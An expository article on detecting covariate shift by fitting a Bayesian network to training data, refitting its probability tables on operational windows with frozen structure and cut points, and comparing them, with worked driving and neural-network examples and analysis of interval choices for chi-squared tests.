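# Detecting covariate shift by comparing two probabilistic models with the same structure

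## Covariate shift and the idea of fitting one structure twice

A predictive model is a program that learns from recorded examples, called the training data, to predict an outcome Y from a set of inputs X. For example, it might predict whether a patient has a disease from a medical record, or whether a pedestrian is in the road from a camera image. Covariate shift occurs when the distribution of the inputs, P(X), differs between training and use, while the distribution of the outcome given the inputs, P(Y | X), stays the same. P(X) describes how often each combination of input values occurs.

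In the opening chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, Amos Storkey traces the term "covariate shift" to a 2000 paper by Hidetoshi Shimodaira. Storkey's example is a model that predicts a person's risk of lung cancer in five years from recent smoking habits. A public smoking ban changes how many people smoke and how much, but not the risk that goes with any given habit.

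Storkey argues that covariate shift doesn't cause trouble for a correct model, because if the model has P(Y | X) right everywhere, its prediction for a given smoker is right however many such smokers there are. But most models are only approximately right, and mostly where they had plenty of training data. For example, when a straight line is fitted to points that follow a curve, the best line depends on where most of the points lie. If new points lie mostly elsewhere on the curve, a line that did well in training can be badly off.

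The causes are often ordinary. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. It also lists blurred cameras, fog heavier than the designers allowed for, and a car designed for American roads but imported to Britain. Operators usually have to detect such changes from the inputs alone, because true outcomes arrive late or cost money to collect. Many operators do not check at all. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

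### Label shift and concept drift

Covariate shift is easy to confuse with label shift and concept drift. In label shift, P(Y) changes while P(X | Y), the distribution of inputs among cases with a given outcome, stays the same. Dolin and colleagues give the example of winter, when more patients have flu but those patients look much like flu patients in summer. In concept drift, P(Y | X) changes, and the strict definition also requires P(X) to stay the same. New clinical guidelines can cause concept drift by altering how symptoms relate to outcomes, so that patients with identical records have different prospects before and after the change.

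A detector that uses only inputs cannot cleanly distinguish covariate shift, label shift and concept drift. P(X) is the average of P(X | Y) over the possible outcomes, weighted by P(Y), so label shift normally changes P(X) too and can set off the same alarm. Pure concept drift leaves P(X) unchanged, so no amount of input data can reveal it. An alarm therefore shows only that P(X) changed. Calling the change covariate shift also assumes that P(Y | X) stayed the same, which input data cannot confirm and which Dolin and colleagues describe as typically unverifiable without explicit testing.

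### Testing whether two samples differ

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, treat shift detection as a two-sample test. One sample comes from the training distribution p and the other from the distribution q that the model encounters in use. The null hypothesis is that p = q, and the alternative is that they differ. Two samples will not match exactly even when p = q, so the test summarizes their mismatch in one number, the test statistic, and compares it with the values that chance alone would produce.

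This comparison produces a p-value. The American Statistical Association's *The ASA Statement on p values* (2016) informally defines a p-value as the probability, under a specified statistical model, that a summary of the data would be at least as extreme as the one observed. In a two-sample test, the specified model is the null hypothesis.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 training images (0.20) and 130 of the 500 most recent images (0.26) show wet weather. If the true rate is the same in both periods, the best estimate of it is 330/1,500 = 0.22, and the difference between the two proportions has a standard deviation of √(0.22 × 0.78 × (1/1,000 + 1/500)), or about 0.023. The observed difference of 0.06 is 2.6 times this standard deviation. The p-value, which is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large in either direction, is about 0.008.

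The p-value is the probability of seeing data at least this lopsided if the weather stayed the same. It differs from the probability that the weather stayed the same, which is usually higher. The operator picks a threshold in advance, often 0.05, and raises an alarm when the p-value falls below it. With a threshold of 0.05, about one test in twenty will raise an alarm when nothing has changed.

### Why one input at a time is not enough

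The simplest way to monitor many inputs is to run a test like this on each one. But the relationships between inputs can change while each input's own distribution stays the same, and separate tests would miss this.

A driving system might record three properties of every camera image: weather W (dry or wet), light L (day or night) and image contrast C (low or high). In the training data, P(wet) = 0.20 and P(night) = 0.30, and weather and light are independent. The probability of low contrast is 0.05 on a dry day, 0.30 on a dry night, 0.20 on a wet day and 0.60 on a wet night. Weighting these four probabilities by how often each situation occurs gives an overall probability of 0.164.

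Kulinski, Bagchi and Inouye (2021), in *Feature Shift Detection*, study an attacker who takes over one sensor and loops its readings from a previous day. Their experiments imitate this by shuffling one sensor's column of data, which keeps every reading but removes any relationship to the other sensors' readings. If the rain sensor's readings were shuffled this way, it would still report wet weather 20% of the time. Night would still make up 30% of the images, and low contrast 16.4%. Separate tests on rain, night and contrast would find nothing beyond chance, however much data they had.

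The relation between the recorded weather and the contrast has changed because the reading now carries no information about the real weather. Whether the recorded weather is dry or wet, the rate of low contrast is 0.80 × 0.05 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.08 by day and 0.80 × 0.30 + 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.36 by night.

| Recorded weather and light | Share of images | P(low contrast) in training | P(low contrast) with looped rain readings |
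|---|---|---|---|
| Dry day | 0.56 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Dry night | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Wet day | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Wet night | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.36 |

These figures are calculated from the training probabilities, but the problem is well known in practice. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) describes covariate shift as challenging to detect when every single-feature distribution stays the same and only the dependence between features changes, and notes that single-feature tests return false negatives in this case. *When Marginals Match but Structure Fails* (2026) points out that two datasets can agree on each variable separately but have opposite correlations, so a regression line fitted to one slopes the opposite way from a line fitted to the other.

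*Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026) tested detectors on a related problem, concept drift with P(X) held constant, using five families of benchmark data streams. On four of the five, the chi-squared test and three other per-variable measures for categorical data caught none of the changes, while tests on the joint distribution caught all of them in every family. Holding P(X) constant left per-variable measures no change in the inputs to detect, so I would not read the gap as an estimate of what happens under ordinary covariate shift, where the distributions of individual inputs usually change too.

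One remedy is to count every combination of values and compare the two sets of counts, but this works well only when there are few combinations. The three driving variables have only eight, whereas ten variables with five values each have 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625, and a batch of 10,000 images would leave more than 99.8% of them empty. Some joint tests don't require counting combinations, but Rabanser and colleagues note that the power of kernel-based ones, meaning their probability of detecting a real change, decays badly as the number of dimensions grows. Kulinski and colleagues also object that a joint test cannot show which sensor is at fault, because it gives a single result for all the inputs together.

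### One table per variable

A Bayesian network is a compromise between testing inputs separately and tabulating them all together. *A Tutorial on Learning With Bayesian Networks* (Heckerman, 1996) defines it as a directed graph without cycles, in which each variable is a node with arrows running into it from its parents, together with a probability distribution for each variable given its parents. If the variables have a finite number of values, these distributions are tables, one per variable, with one row for every combination of the parents' values.

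The reason this saves anything starts from a rule that holds for any distribution at all, the chain rule:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The last factors are as unwieldy as the full table, since each conditions on everything before it. Often, though, a variable depends directly on only a few of the earlier ones. In Heckerman's example of credit-card fraud, whether someone has just bought petrol with the card depends on whether a thief has it, and given that, the owner's age and sex add nothing. Dropping the irrelevant conditions leaves

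P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∏ᵢ P(xᵢ | parents of xᵢ)

In the driving example, weather and light have no parents and contrast has both of them as parents, so P(W, L, C) = P(W) × P(L) × P(C | W, L). The probability of a wet night with low contrast is 0.20 × 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.036. The network needs six numbers: one for weather, one for light and four for contrast. The full joint table needs seven, only one more. The difference is much larger with ten variables that each have five values and at most two parents. Each variable's table then has at most 25 rows of four free probabilities, so the network needs at most 1,000 numbers, compared with nearly ten million for the full joint table.

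Having fewer numbers to estimate should also make a change easier to detect, because there is more data for each number. *A Bartlett-type correction for likelihood ratio tests* makes this point for continuous, normally distributed variables. When two populations share a known graph, using the graph improves the power of a test for equality, even where there is enough data to test without it.

The drawback is that every missing arrow is an assumption. The driving network has no arrow between weather and light. If rain began to fall mostly at night, but the total amounts of rain and darkness stayed the same, all six numbers would be unchanged and comparing the tables would reveal no shift. The comparison can detect changes in how inputs go together only where the network's arrows allow for them, so it is important to choose the arrows well.

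### The method in four steps

1. **Fit.** Choose the variables, their possible values and the arrows between them, and estimate the probability tables from the training data. The result is the training model.
2. **Freeze the structure.** Keep the variables, values and arrows exactly as they are. Only the probabilities may change from here on.
3. **Refit.** Collect a batch of data from the system in use, called a window, and estimate every table again from that window alone. The result is the operational model.
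4. **Compare.** Set the two models' tables side by side, and test whether they differ by more than two samples from one distribution would.

Freezing the structure makes the comparison simple because every row in the operational model's tables has a counterpart with the same meaning in the training model. If the arrows could also change, the two models might have different tables altogether, and some of the difference between them would come from noise in choosing the arrows.

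Using the same structure also has a firmer justification, which is that two distributions that factorise along the same graph are equal exactly when their tables agree in every row whose combination of parent values can occur. Equal tables multiply out to equal joint probabilities. Conversely, the joint probabilities determine each conditional probability by division, provided that the divisor is not zero. The null hypothesis that P(X) has not changed therefore splits into small claims, one for each row, and each row belongs to a single variable.

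Suppose P(wet) rises from 0.20 to 0.40 and nothing else changes. The overall probability of low contrast then rises from 0.164 to 0.203, so with enough data, separate tests would flag both weather and contrast. Comparing the tables would show a change only in the weather table, because contrast still depends on weather and light as it did in training. With the looped rain sensor, the weather and light tables match, but all four rows of the contrast table differ.

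In *Abstraction and Symbolic Execution of Deep Neural Networks with Bayesian Approximation*, Berthier, Alshareef and colleagues (2021) proposed this method for monitoring neural networks, using summaries of a network's internal activity as the variables. Comparing fitted distributions is an older statistical idea. In *A Hypothesis Test for Equality of Bayesian Network Models*, Almudevar (2010) built a two-sample test for Bayesian networks fitted to gene-expression data from two groups, though that test refits the arrows as well as the probabilities.

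## Choosing the variables and fixing the structure

Comparing tables can reveal only changes in what the variables record. Two kinds of variable are in use, measured attributes and hidden features. A measured attribute is a property with a meaning outside the predictive model, such as a sensor reading, an entry in a patient's record or a description of a scene. A hidden feature is a low-dimensional summary of the activations (the numbers the units compute for a given input) in one layer of a neural network.

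### Measured attributes

Heckerman divides the choice of variables into four tasks: settle what the model is for, list the observations that might be relevant, decide which are worth modelling, and organise those into variables whose values are mutually exclusive and cover every case. Covering every case matters especially in monitoring, because the operator fixes the values before seeing any operational data. If a weather variable has only the values "dry" and "wet", the monitoring software has to count each snowy image as one of these or leave it out, and any of these choices can hide the change. Including an "other" value from the start avoids this problem, even if no training image has that value.

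*Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Latent Space of β-VAE for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) describes driving scenes in which every image has labels such as precipitation and brightness. A neural network made errors on a scene with more precipitation than its training data contained. If precipitation were a variable in the two models, its probability table would show this change directly.

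In medicine, some attributes appear only in free text. *Patient-level Information Extraction by Consistent Integration of Textual and Tabular Evidence* (2025) combines a Bayesian network with classifiers that extract symptoms from clinical notes. A symptom extracted this way can serve as a variable, but its probability table may change when doctors change how they write notes, even if the patients are much the same.

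The size of the tables depends on how many possible values each variable has, as well as on the number of arrows. *Stable Structure Learning with HC-Stable and Tabu-Stable Algorithms* (Kitson and Constantinou, 2025) lists two networks over measured attributes that have 46 arrows each. The network for monitoring patients has 37 variables and 509 free probabilities. The network for mildew in wheat has 35 variables and 540,150 free probabilities, mostly because its variables have more possible values.

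### Hidden features

Someone has to think of a measured attribute in advance and find a way to record it. Hidden features don't require this, which is useful for images, where individual pixels mean little on their own. A trained network normally computes the same activations for the same input, so a change in the distribution of its hidden features means that P(X) has changed. But P(X) can change without affecting that distribution, because the features discard most of the detail in the input.

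The designer also has to decide which layers to use. In *A Semantic Testing Approach for Deep Neural Networks Using Bayesian Network Abstraction*, Alshareef (2023) writes that early layers represent simple patterns such as edges, and deeper layers represent the shapes of objects. Alshareef's experiments used features from three layers of each network: two that directly follow a block of convolutions (filters that slide across the image) and one a few layers before the output. This choice was based on Alshareef's belief that activations there capture patterns relevant to the network's decisions, not on a comparison of layers.

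*Distance-based detection of out-of-distribution silent failures for Covid-19 lung lesion segmentation* (2022) compared layers for a different kind of detector. It reported the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the detector ranks a randomly chosen shifted input above a randomly chosen ordinary one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. For shifts between datasets, convolutional features from the middle of the network gave an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.81 for those from the first block. For artificially altered scans, the AUCs were 0.86 and 0.21. A detector that compares probability tables might work better with other layers, but these differences are large enough to justify trying several.

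### Where the arrows come from

Experts can often supply the arrows. Heckerman advises drawing an arrow from each cause to its immediate effects, which gives a valid structure in almost all cases. In the credit-card example, fraud, age and sex each have an arrow to jewellery purchases. Drawing arrows this way requires no data, and each row of a table then describes something an engineer can investigate, such as how often wet nights produce low contrast.

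Ignoring causes can add unnecessary arrows. Suppose the designer of the driving network starts with contrast and makes it a parent of both weather and light. Weather and light then need an arrow between them, because they are related among images with the same contrast. Among low-contrast images, 72% of the dry ones were taken at night, compared with 56% of the wet ones. The network now has an arrow between every pair of variables and needs seven numbers instead of six.

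Another option is to learn the arrows from the training data, which can uncover relationships that no expert thought of. A common algorithm, hill climbing, starts with no arrows and repeatedly makes whichever single addition, removal or reversal most improves a score. One widely used score, BIC, is the log-likelihood (the logarithm of the probability of the data under the fitted network) minus (log N)/2 for every free probability, where N is the number of rows of data. An extra arrow therefore improves the score only if it raises the log-likelihood by more than the penalty for the free probabilities it adds.

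A learned structure can depend heavily on the order of the columns in the data, which is often arbitrary. Kitson and Constantinou (2022), in *The Impact of Variable Ordering on Bayesian Network Structure Learning*, generated data from 16 known networks with 8 to 109 variables and tried to recover the graphs. For many common algorithms, column order affected the result more than the sample size, the score or the algorithm's settings did.

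Kitson and Constantinou (2025) trace the cause in a small medical network called Asia, using 10,000 rows of data. The first arrow that hill climbing adds connects bronchitis and shortness of breath. Both directions improve the score equally, so the algorithm follows the alphabetical order of the columns, which happens to give the right direction. The next arrow has a similar tie, but alphabetical order gives the wrong direction. That error leads to another reversed arrow and to an arrow that should not be there. To fix this, their Tabu-Stable algorithm breaks ties using an order calculated from the data's own distribution. Column order then matters only if two variables are effectively duplicates.

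Learning the structure from training data also tends to leave out relationships that were absent in training, even though the operator may want to detect them if they appear later. In the driving example, weather and light are independent in training. With 1,000 training images, the penalty for adding an arrow between them is (log 1,000)/2, or about 3.5, while fitting chance patterns with that arrow improves the log-likelihood by only about 0.5 on average. The improvement exceeds the penalty less than 1% of the time, so the algorithm will almost always leave weather and light unconnected.

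For hidden features, the arrows can follow the order of the neural network's layers. Each layer computes its values from the layer before, so the arrows run from earlier layers to later ones. This method needs no expert, search or tie-breaking, but it includes arrows whether or not the data support them, which can make the tables larger than necessary.

### Building the network from hidden features

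Berthier and colleagues build their Bayesian network from a trained neural network as follows:

1. Run the training inputs through the neural network and record the neuron values in each chosen layer. They take these values before the activation function, which is a simple nonlinear step such as replacing negative numbers with zero.
2. Reduce each layer's values to a few hidden features, using principal component analysis (PCA) or independent component analysis (ICA).
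3. Cut the range of each feature into intervals and make each feature a node, with the intervals as its possible values.
4. Draw an arrow from every feature of one layer to every feature of the next.
5. Estimate the tables. Features in the first chosen layer have no parents, so each has a table with a single row. Every other feature's table has one row for each combination of intervals in the layer before.

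PCA finds the direction in which a layer's values vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. The designer keeps the first few. ICA instead finds components that are as statistically independent as possible, by making their distributions as unlike a normal distribution as it can. With either method, a feature is a weighted sum of neuron values plus a constant. A change confined to the directions dropped after PCA would not affect the features, even if it were large compared with the variation in training.

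One example is a small network that recognises handwritten digits with about 98% accuracy. The analysis uses three of its layers, which compute 5,408, 42 and 10 values for each image. Taking two features from each layer and splitting each feature into two intervals reduces these 5,460 values to six binary variables. The Bayesian network then has 18 free probabilities, one for each of the two features in the first layer and four for each of the other four features.

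Berthier and colleagues warn that the tables grow exponentially with the number of features in the preceding layer. If each layer has f features and each feature has m intervals, every table after the first layer has mᶠ rows, with m − 1 free probabilities in each row. In *Weight-based Semantic Testing Approach for Deep Neural Networks*, Alshareef, Berthier and colleagues give an example with three layers, three features per layer and five intervals per feature. The following figures, calculated from the formula, show how quickly a three-layer network grows.

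| Features per layer | Intervals per feature | Rows in each later table | Free probabilities in the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 18 |
| 3 | 5 | 125 | 3,012 |
| 4 | 5 | 625 | 20,016 |
| 3 | 10 | 1,000 | 54,027 |

This is why Alshareef limited the experiments to three features per layer, which allowed five or ten intervals while keeping the tables a reasonable size.

For monitoring, Berthier and colleagues write the training model as (V, E, P), where V is the set of nodes, E the set of arrows and P the set of probability tables. They define the operational model as (V, E, P′), which differs only in its tables. They do not specify how large a difference between P and P′ counts as a shift.

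Keeping the same nodes also means keeping the same formulas for the features. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so rerunning PCA on each window could multiply a feature by −1. Its high values would become low ones and its table would change, even if the inputs had not changed.

### Why the structure stays frozen

Learning the arrows again for each window would cause a similar problem. For example, a network of only weather and contrast can have its arrow in either direction. If the arrow runs from weather to contrast, the tables contain P(wet) = 0.20, P(low contrast | dry) = 0.125 and P(low contrast | wet) = 0.32. If it runs the other way, they contain P(low contrast) = 0.164, P(wet | low contrast) = 0.39 and P(wet | high contrast) = 0.16. Both networks describe the same distribution, but no entry in one has a counterpart in the other. A different column order could be enough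 to make the learning algorithm switch between them.

The learned structure also depends on the size of the window. With 1,000 images, the arrow between weather and contrast improves the log-likelihood by about 20, far more than the BIC penalty of 3.5. With 100 images, the average improvement is about 2.4 and the penalty is 2.3, so the algorithm includes the arrow roughly half the time. A large training set and a small window could therefore produce different graphs even if they came from the same distribution. A detector that relearns the structure has to allow for such differences, which freezing the structure prevents.

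Alshareef compares probability tables on a fixed structure, using a Bayesian network with two features from each of three layers. The experiment involved randomly moving the recorded values of one feature into neighbouring intervals, re-estimating all the tables and measuring the mean squared change in each. Moving the values of a second-layer feature changed its own table by 0.014 and the tables of the two third-layer features by 0.011 and 0.008. The other three tables did not change.

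This pattern follows from the arithmetic, because the experiment altered one column of data and only those three tables use it. A real change in the input images could alter many features at once, so it would probably affect more tables.

### Changes that leave every table the same

With a fixed structure, the comparison can miss a change in the relationship between two unconnected variables. For example, if rain starts to fall mostly at night, P(X) can change without any table changing.

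Suppose P(wet and night) rises from 0.06 to 0.15, while P(wet) stays at 0.20 and P(night) stays at 0.30. The probabilities of the other three combinations must change as follows.

| Weather and light | Share in training | Share in use | P(low contrast), both periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry day | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| Dry night | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Wet day | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Wet night | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.60 |

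The weather and light tables are the same as before. So is the contrast table, because the probability of low contrast in each situation has not changed. But the overall probability of low contrast has risen from 0.164 to

0.65 × 0.05 + 0.15 × 0.30 + 0.05 × 0.20 + 0.15 × 0.60 = 0.1775,

or about 0.178. The operational model cannot reproduce this figure. Its tables treat weather and light as independent, so they still imply 0.164. Collecting more data would not help, because the estimates would only settle more firmly on the same values.

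Such a change can matter. If a pedestrian detector fails 20% of the time on wet nights and 2% of the time otherwise, its overall failure rate would rise from 3.1% to 4.7% without any change in the tables.

This gap is different from concept drift, which input data cannot reveal. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) demonstrates that limitation by scrambling the labels in ten datasets while leaving the inputs unchanged. On nine of them, the AUC of its label-free detector stayed within 0.03 of the no-shift baseline, even though accuracy fell by 52 to 98 percentage points. In the driving example, by contrast, the inputs have changed, and counting wet nights would reveal the change.

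The layered network has the same gap, because its first layer has no arrows between features. These features may become related in use, even though PCA makes them uncorrelated in the training data and ICA tries to make them independent.

Suppose that two first-layer features are each high half the time and are independent in training, so both are high for 25% of inputs. In use, both are high for 40% of inputs and both are low for another 40%, but each is still high half the time. Their correlation has risen from 0 to 0.6, but their tables are the same. Suppose also that a second-layer feature is high with probability 0.9 when both parents are high, 0.2 when only one is, and 0.1 when neither is. The probability that this feature is high rises from 0.35 in training to 0.44 in use, though its table is also unchanged.

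This example shows that the gap exists but doesn't show how often it occurs. A real shift that changes the correlation between first-layer features may well change a later table too, because later layers respond to all of a layer's activations, including those the designer's few features leave out. But missing arrows are common in these networks. Three features in each of three layers form 36 pairs, and 18 of those have no arrow: nine within a layer and nine between the first and third layers.

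### Ways to close the gap

The simplest remedy is to add an arrow from weather to light. The light table then has one row for dry weather and one for wet weather. In training, the probability of night is 0.30 in both rows. After the change, it is 0.19 in dry weather and 0.75 in wet weather, so the shift would be easy to detect. The designer has to add the arrow to both models and re-estimate the training tables.

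Connecting all the features in the first layer of the layered network would add relatively few probabilities. With three features and five intervals each, their tables would need 124 free probabilities instead of 12, in a network that already has about 3,000. Doing the same in later layers would add many more, because the features there already have three parents. A feature with two more parents from its own layer would have a table with 3,125 rows.

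One can also leave the graph as it is and test the missing arrows directly on the new data. If weather and light were independent, a window of 500 images would contain about 30 wet nights, with a standard deviation of about 5. The changed distribution would produce about 75. Watching contrast alone would be much less effective, since the expected number of low-contrast images would rise only from 82 to 89, less than one standard deviation.

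Some missing arrows imply independence only among cases with the same parent values, so the operator has to test these separately for each parent configuration. If the tables match and all the independences implied by the graph hold in both periods, then P(X) has not changed. With limited data, the operator can only check this approximately. The operator should also test the independences on the training data, because an independence that never held there reflects a fault in the graph rather than shift.

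A third remedy is to compare how often each pair of feature values occurs together in the two datasets, without assuming independence. Nine features with five intervals each form 36 pairs with 25 combinations per pair, or 900 counts, far fewer than the nearly two million combinations of all nine.

For numeric variables, *Runtime Uncertainty Monitoring for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems Using Bayesian Networks* (2026) uses an even shorter summary. It calculates the correlation between every pair of variables in each dataset, then reduces the differences between the datasets' correlations to a single number. In the driving example, the correlation between wet weather and night would rise from 0 to 0.49.

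Pairwise checks can still miss changes that involve three or more variables. For example, three features could be independent in training, each high half the time. If the third later became high exactly when only one of the other two was high, every pair would still look independent, even though any two would now determine the third.

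## Cutting continuous variables into intervals

A probability table has one entry for each value a variable can take, so the variable must have a finite number of values. A measurement recorded to many decimal places almost never repeats. If image brightness were recorded this way, nearly all of 500 new images would have a brightness that no training image had, and the brightness tables for the training and new images would share almost no entries. Hidden features have the same problem because they are weighted sums of neuron values. Discretisation solves it by cutting the variable's range into intervals and recording only the interval each value falls in.

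A drawback of cutting a variable into intervals is that its own table cannot show values shifting within an interval. The position and number of the cuts therefore determine which changes the comparison can detect.

### Where to put the cuts

Berthier and colleagues describe three ways to place the cuts, all based on the training data.

Equal-width intervals divide the range from the smallest to the largest training value into k equal parts. They give sparsely populated regions their own intervals, so they show changes in the tails well. But their width depends only on the two most extreme values. Suppose a feature runs from −4 to 4 in training, except for one faulty reading of 40. With five intervals, each is 8.8 wide, and every value but the faulty one falls in the first. Almost no change in the feature's distribution would then show up in the table.

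Equally filled intervals, also called quantile bins, each hold about the same number of training values. One outlier hardly affects them, and every table entry is estimated from enough data. Their weakness is that the intervals at the ends are wide. If a tenth of the values moved from just inside the top interval to far beyond anything in training, the table would stay the same. *Comparison of different goodness-of-fit tests* also objects to equally filled bins because wide bins can hide outliers.

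The third method starts from a density estimate, a smooth curve made by placing a small bell curve on each training value and adding them up. It cuts wherever the density crosses a chosen minimum, and at any pronounced low point above that minimum. This suits a feature whose values form separate groups, such as brightness by day and by night, because the table then records each group's share. However, a shift within a group may barely change these shares. If two groups have means of −3 and 3 and standard deviations of 1, the low point between them is at 0. If the upper group's mean then moved to 4, a full standard deviation, the share of its values above the cut would rise only from 99.9% to almost 100%.

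Berthier and colleagues also extend the equal-width and equally filled methods with two outer intervals, one below the smallest training value and one above the largest. These intervals hold no training data and are very sensitive to values outside the training range. If nothing has changed, the probability that a new value falls outside the range of N training values is 2/(N + 1). With 20,000 training values and a window of 500 new ones, the expected number of such values is 0.05, so even two would be unusual. The outer intervals do not help detect shifts within the training range.

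In *Quantifying the Importance of Latent Features in Neural Networks*, Alshareef, Berthier and colleagues (2022) divided each feature into 5 or 10 intervals, either equally wide or holding equal numbers of data points, with and without the outer intervals. The choice of intervals affected how clearly a shift showed up. They left density-based cuts for later work.

### Why the cut points stay frozen

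The cut points are part of the structure, so the operational model has to use the ones calculated from the training data. Recalculating them for each window can erase the change the operator is looking for.

If the software recalculates five equally filled intervals on a new window, each holds 20% of the window, just as each held 20% of the training data. The tables of variables without parents are therefore equal, however far the values have moved. Recalculated equal-width intervals have a similar fault. Adding a constant to every value, or doubling every value, moves the cuts with the data and leaves the table unchanged.

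Recalculation can also attribute the shift to the wrong variable. Suppose that brightness is the only parent of contrast, and that the probability of low contrast is 0.60 when brightness is below 50 and 0.10 when it is above 50. The median brightness is 50 in training, but in use the images are darker and 80% of them fall below 50.

| | Training | In use, cut frozen at 50 | In use, cut moved to the new median |
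|---|---|---|---|
| P(lower brightness interval) | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| P(low contrast), lower interval | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| P(low contrast), upper interval | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

With the frozen cut, the brightness table changes and the contrast table does not, which is correct. With the recalculated cut, the upper interval contains many images darker than 50, so the contrast table changes instead, even though contrast depends on brightness exactly as before.

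When a variable is cut into five equally filled intervals, every entry in its training table is exactly 0.20, but these entries are still estimates. A different training sample would have put the cuts in slightly different places, which adds about as much uncertainty as ordinary sampling error in the table would. With 1,000 training values and a window of 500, the difference between the training and window estimates for an interval has a standard deviation of about 0.022. Treating 0.20 as exact would put this at 0.018 and cause too many false alarms.

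### How many intervals to use

More intervals preserve more detail, but they also give chance more ways to make the tables differ. A normally distributed feature shows how this trade-off works. Measure the feature so that its training mean is 0 and its standard deviation is 1, and suppose that its mean moves to a small number δ in use. The probability of the interval from a to b then changes by approximately

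δ × [φ(a) − φ(b)]

where φ(x) = e^(−x²/2)/√(2π) is the height of the bell curve at x.

A chi-squared test squares the change in each interval, divides by the interval's probability p, and adds up the results. The G-test, the likelihood-ratio test used later for the full comparison, behaves almost identically for small changes. If the training set is so large that its sampling error is negligible, a shift of δ raises the expected test statistic for a window of n values by about

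n × δ² × Σ [φ(a) − φ(b)]² / p

The sum approaches 1 as the intervals get narrower. A test on the average of the raw values would have a rise of n × δ², so the sum is the fraction of the information about the mean that remains after cutting.

With two equally filled intervals, the only cut is at 0, where the curve has a height of 0.399. Each interval contributes 0.399²/0.5 = 0.318, so the fraction is 0.64. With five intervals, the cuts are at ±0.84 and ±0.25, where the heights are 0.280 and 0.386. The absolute differences in height between the two ends of each interval are 0.280, 0.106, 0, 0.106 and 0.280. Their squares add up to 0.179, and dividing by 0.2 gives a fraction of 0.90. The same calculation for ten intervals gives 0.96.

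The drawback of using more intervals is that they add degrees of freedom, the number of probabilities that are free to differ. With k intervals there are k − 1, because the probabilities must add up to 1. For an 80% chance of an alarm at the 5% level, the shift has to raise the statistic by 7.85 with one degree of freedom, 11.94 with four and 15.65 with nine. Dividing this required rise by δ² and by the fraction kept gives the window size. The last column is for a shift of 0.1 standard deviations.

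| Equally filled intervals | Information on the mean kept | Degrees of freedom | Required rise | Values needed in the window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64% | 1 | 7.85 | 1,235 |
| 3 | 79% | 2 | 9.63 | 1,215 |
| 5 | 90% | 4 | 11.94 | 1,330 |
| 10 | 96% | 9 | 15.65 | 1,630 |
| None (test on the raw mean) | 100% | 1 | 7.85 | 785 |

Going from five intervals to ten recovers another 6% of the information but needs about 23% more data. Even the best choice needs about 55% more data than a test on the raw mean, partly because a chi-squared test ignores the order of the intervals. A shift in the mean lowers the probabilities on one side and raises them on the other, but the test would give the same result if those changes were scattered at random. *Comparison of different goodness-of-fit tests* describes the test's power against slowly varying deviations as rather poor.

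Two intervals seem almost as good as three for detecting a change in the mean alone, but two intervals split at the median cannot detect a symmetric change of spread, however much data there is. If the standard deviation doubles and the median stays the same, half of the values still fall on each side of the cut.

Using more intervals makes a change in spread easier to detect. Three equally filled intervals keep 22% of the information about the spread, and detecting a 10% rise in the standard deviation with 80% power then takes a window of about 2,600 values. Five intervals keep 47% and require about 1,500 values, while ten keep 70% and require about 1,200. Ten intervals are therefore the best of the four choices for detecting a change in spread, although they are the worst for a shift in the mean.

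The position of the cuts also matters. The next table gives the same calculation for three sets of cuts. The equal-width intervals run from −4 to 4, roughly the range of 20,000 normally distributed values. The density-based cuts are at −2 and 2, where the bell curve crosses the assumed minimum density. The curve has no low point between them, so the density method makes no other cuts.

| Intervals | Information on the mean kept | Information on the spread kept |
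|---|---|---|
| 5 equally filled | 90% | 47% |
| 5 equally wide | 82% | 69% |
| 3 density-based | 26% | 54% |

### What simulations of chi-squared tests found

Statisticians have disagreed about how many intervals to use since at least 1942, when Mann and Wald proposed a rule. In *A Bayesian χ² test for goodness-of-fit*, Johnson (2004) gives their rule as 3.8 × (n − 1)^0.4 intervals, each holding the same number of values. For 1,000 values, that is about 60 intervals. Johnson notes that later work found this was too many and reduced the test's power, and mentions n^0.4 as a rule of thumb, which gives 16. Sturges' rule, a common default for histograms, gives 11.

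No rule based only on sample size can be right for every kind of change. *A Chi-square Goodness-of-Fit Test for Continuous Distributions against a known Alternative* (Rolke and Gutierrez Gongora, 2020) tested a flat distribution against one with a slight slope, using 2 to 21 intervals. Using two intervals gave the highest power at every sample size, up to 2,000 values. In another experiment, the true distribution had heavier tails than the normal distribution in the null hypothesis. With 1,000 values, equal-width intervals gave an average power of 40%, compared with 18% for equally filled ones. These tests compare one sample with a known distribution, which is close to comparing a window with a very large training set.

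*Power Studies For Goodness-of-Fit and Two-Sample Methods For Univariate Data* (Rolke, 2024) reports a larger study that compared two samples of 500 values each. In twenty of the cases the samples differed only in the mean, in twenty only in the variance, and in twenty only in the kurtosis, which reflects how heavy the tails are. The chi-squared test had the following average power with equally filled intervals.

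| What differs | 10 intervals | 50 intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 51% | 27% |
| Variance | 36% | 28% |
| Kurtosis | 41% | 41% |

Using fewer intervals helped most with detecting shifts in the mean, as the calculation above would suggest, and made no difference for kurtosis. Equal widths were better in some of the variance cases. In one, ten equal-width intervals had a power of 59%, compared with 47% for ten equally filled ones. But the averages over all twenty variance cases were 37% and 36%, so the clear advantage of equal widths in the normal example does not hold in general.

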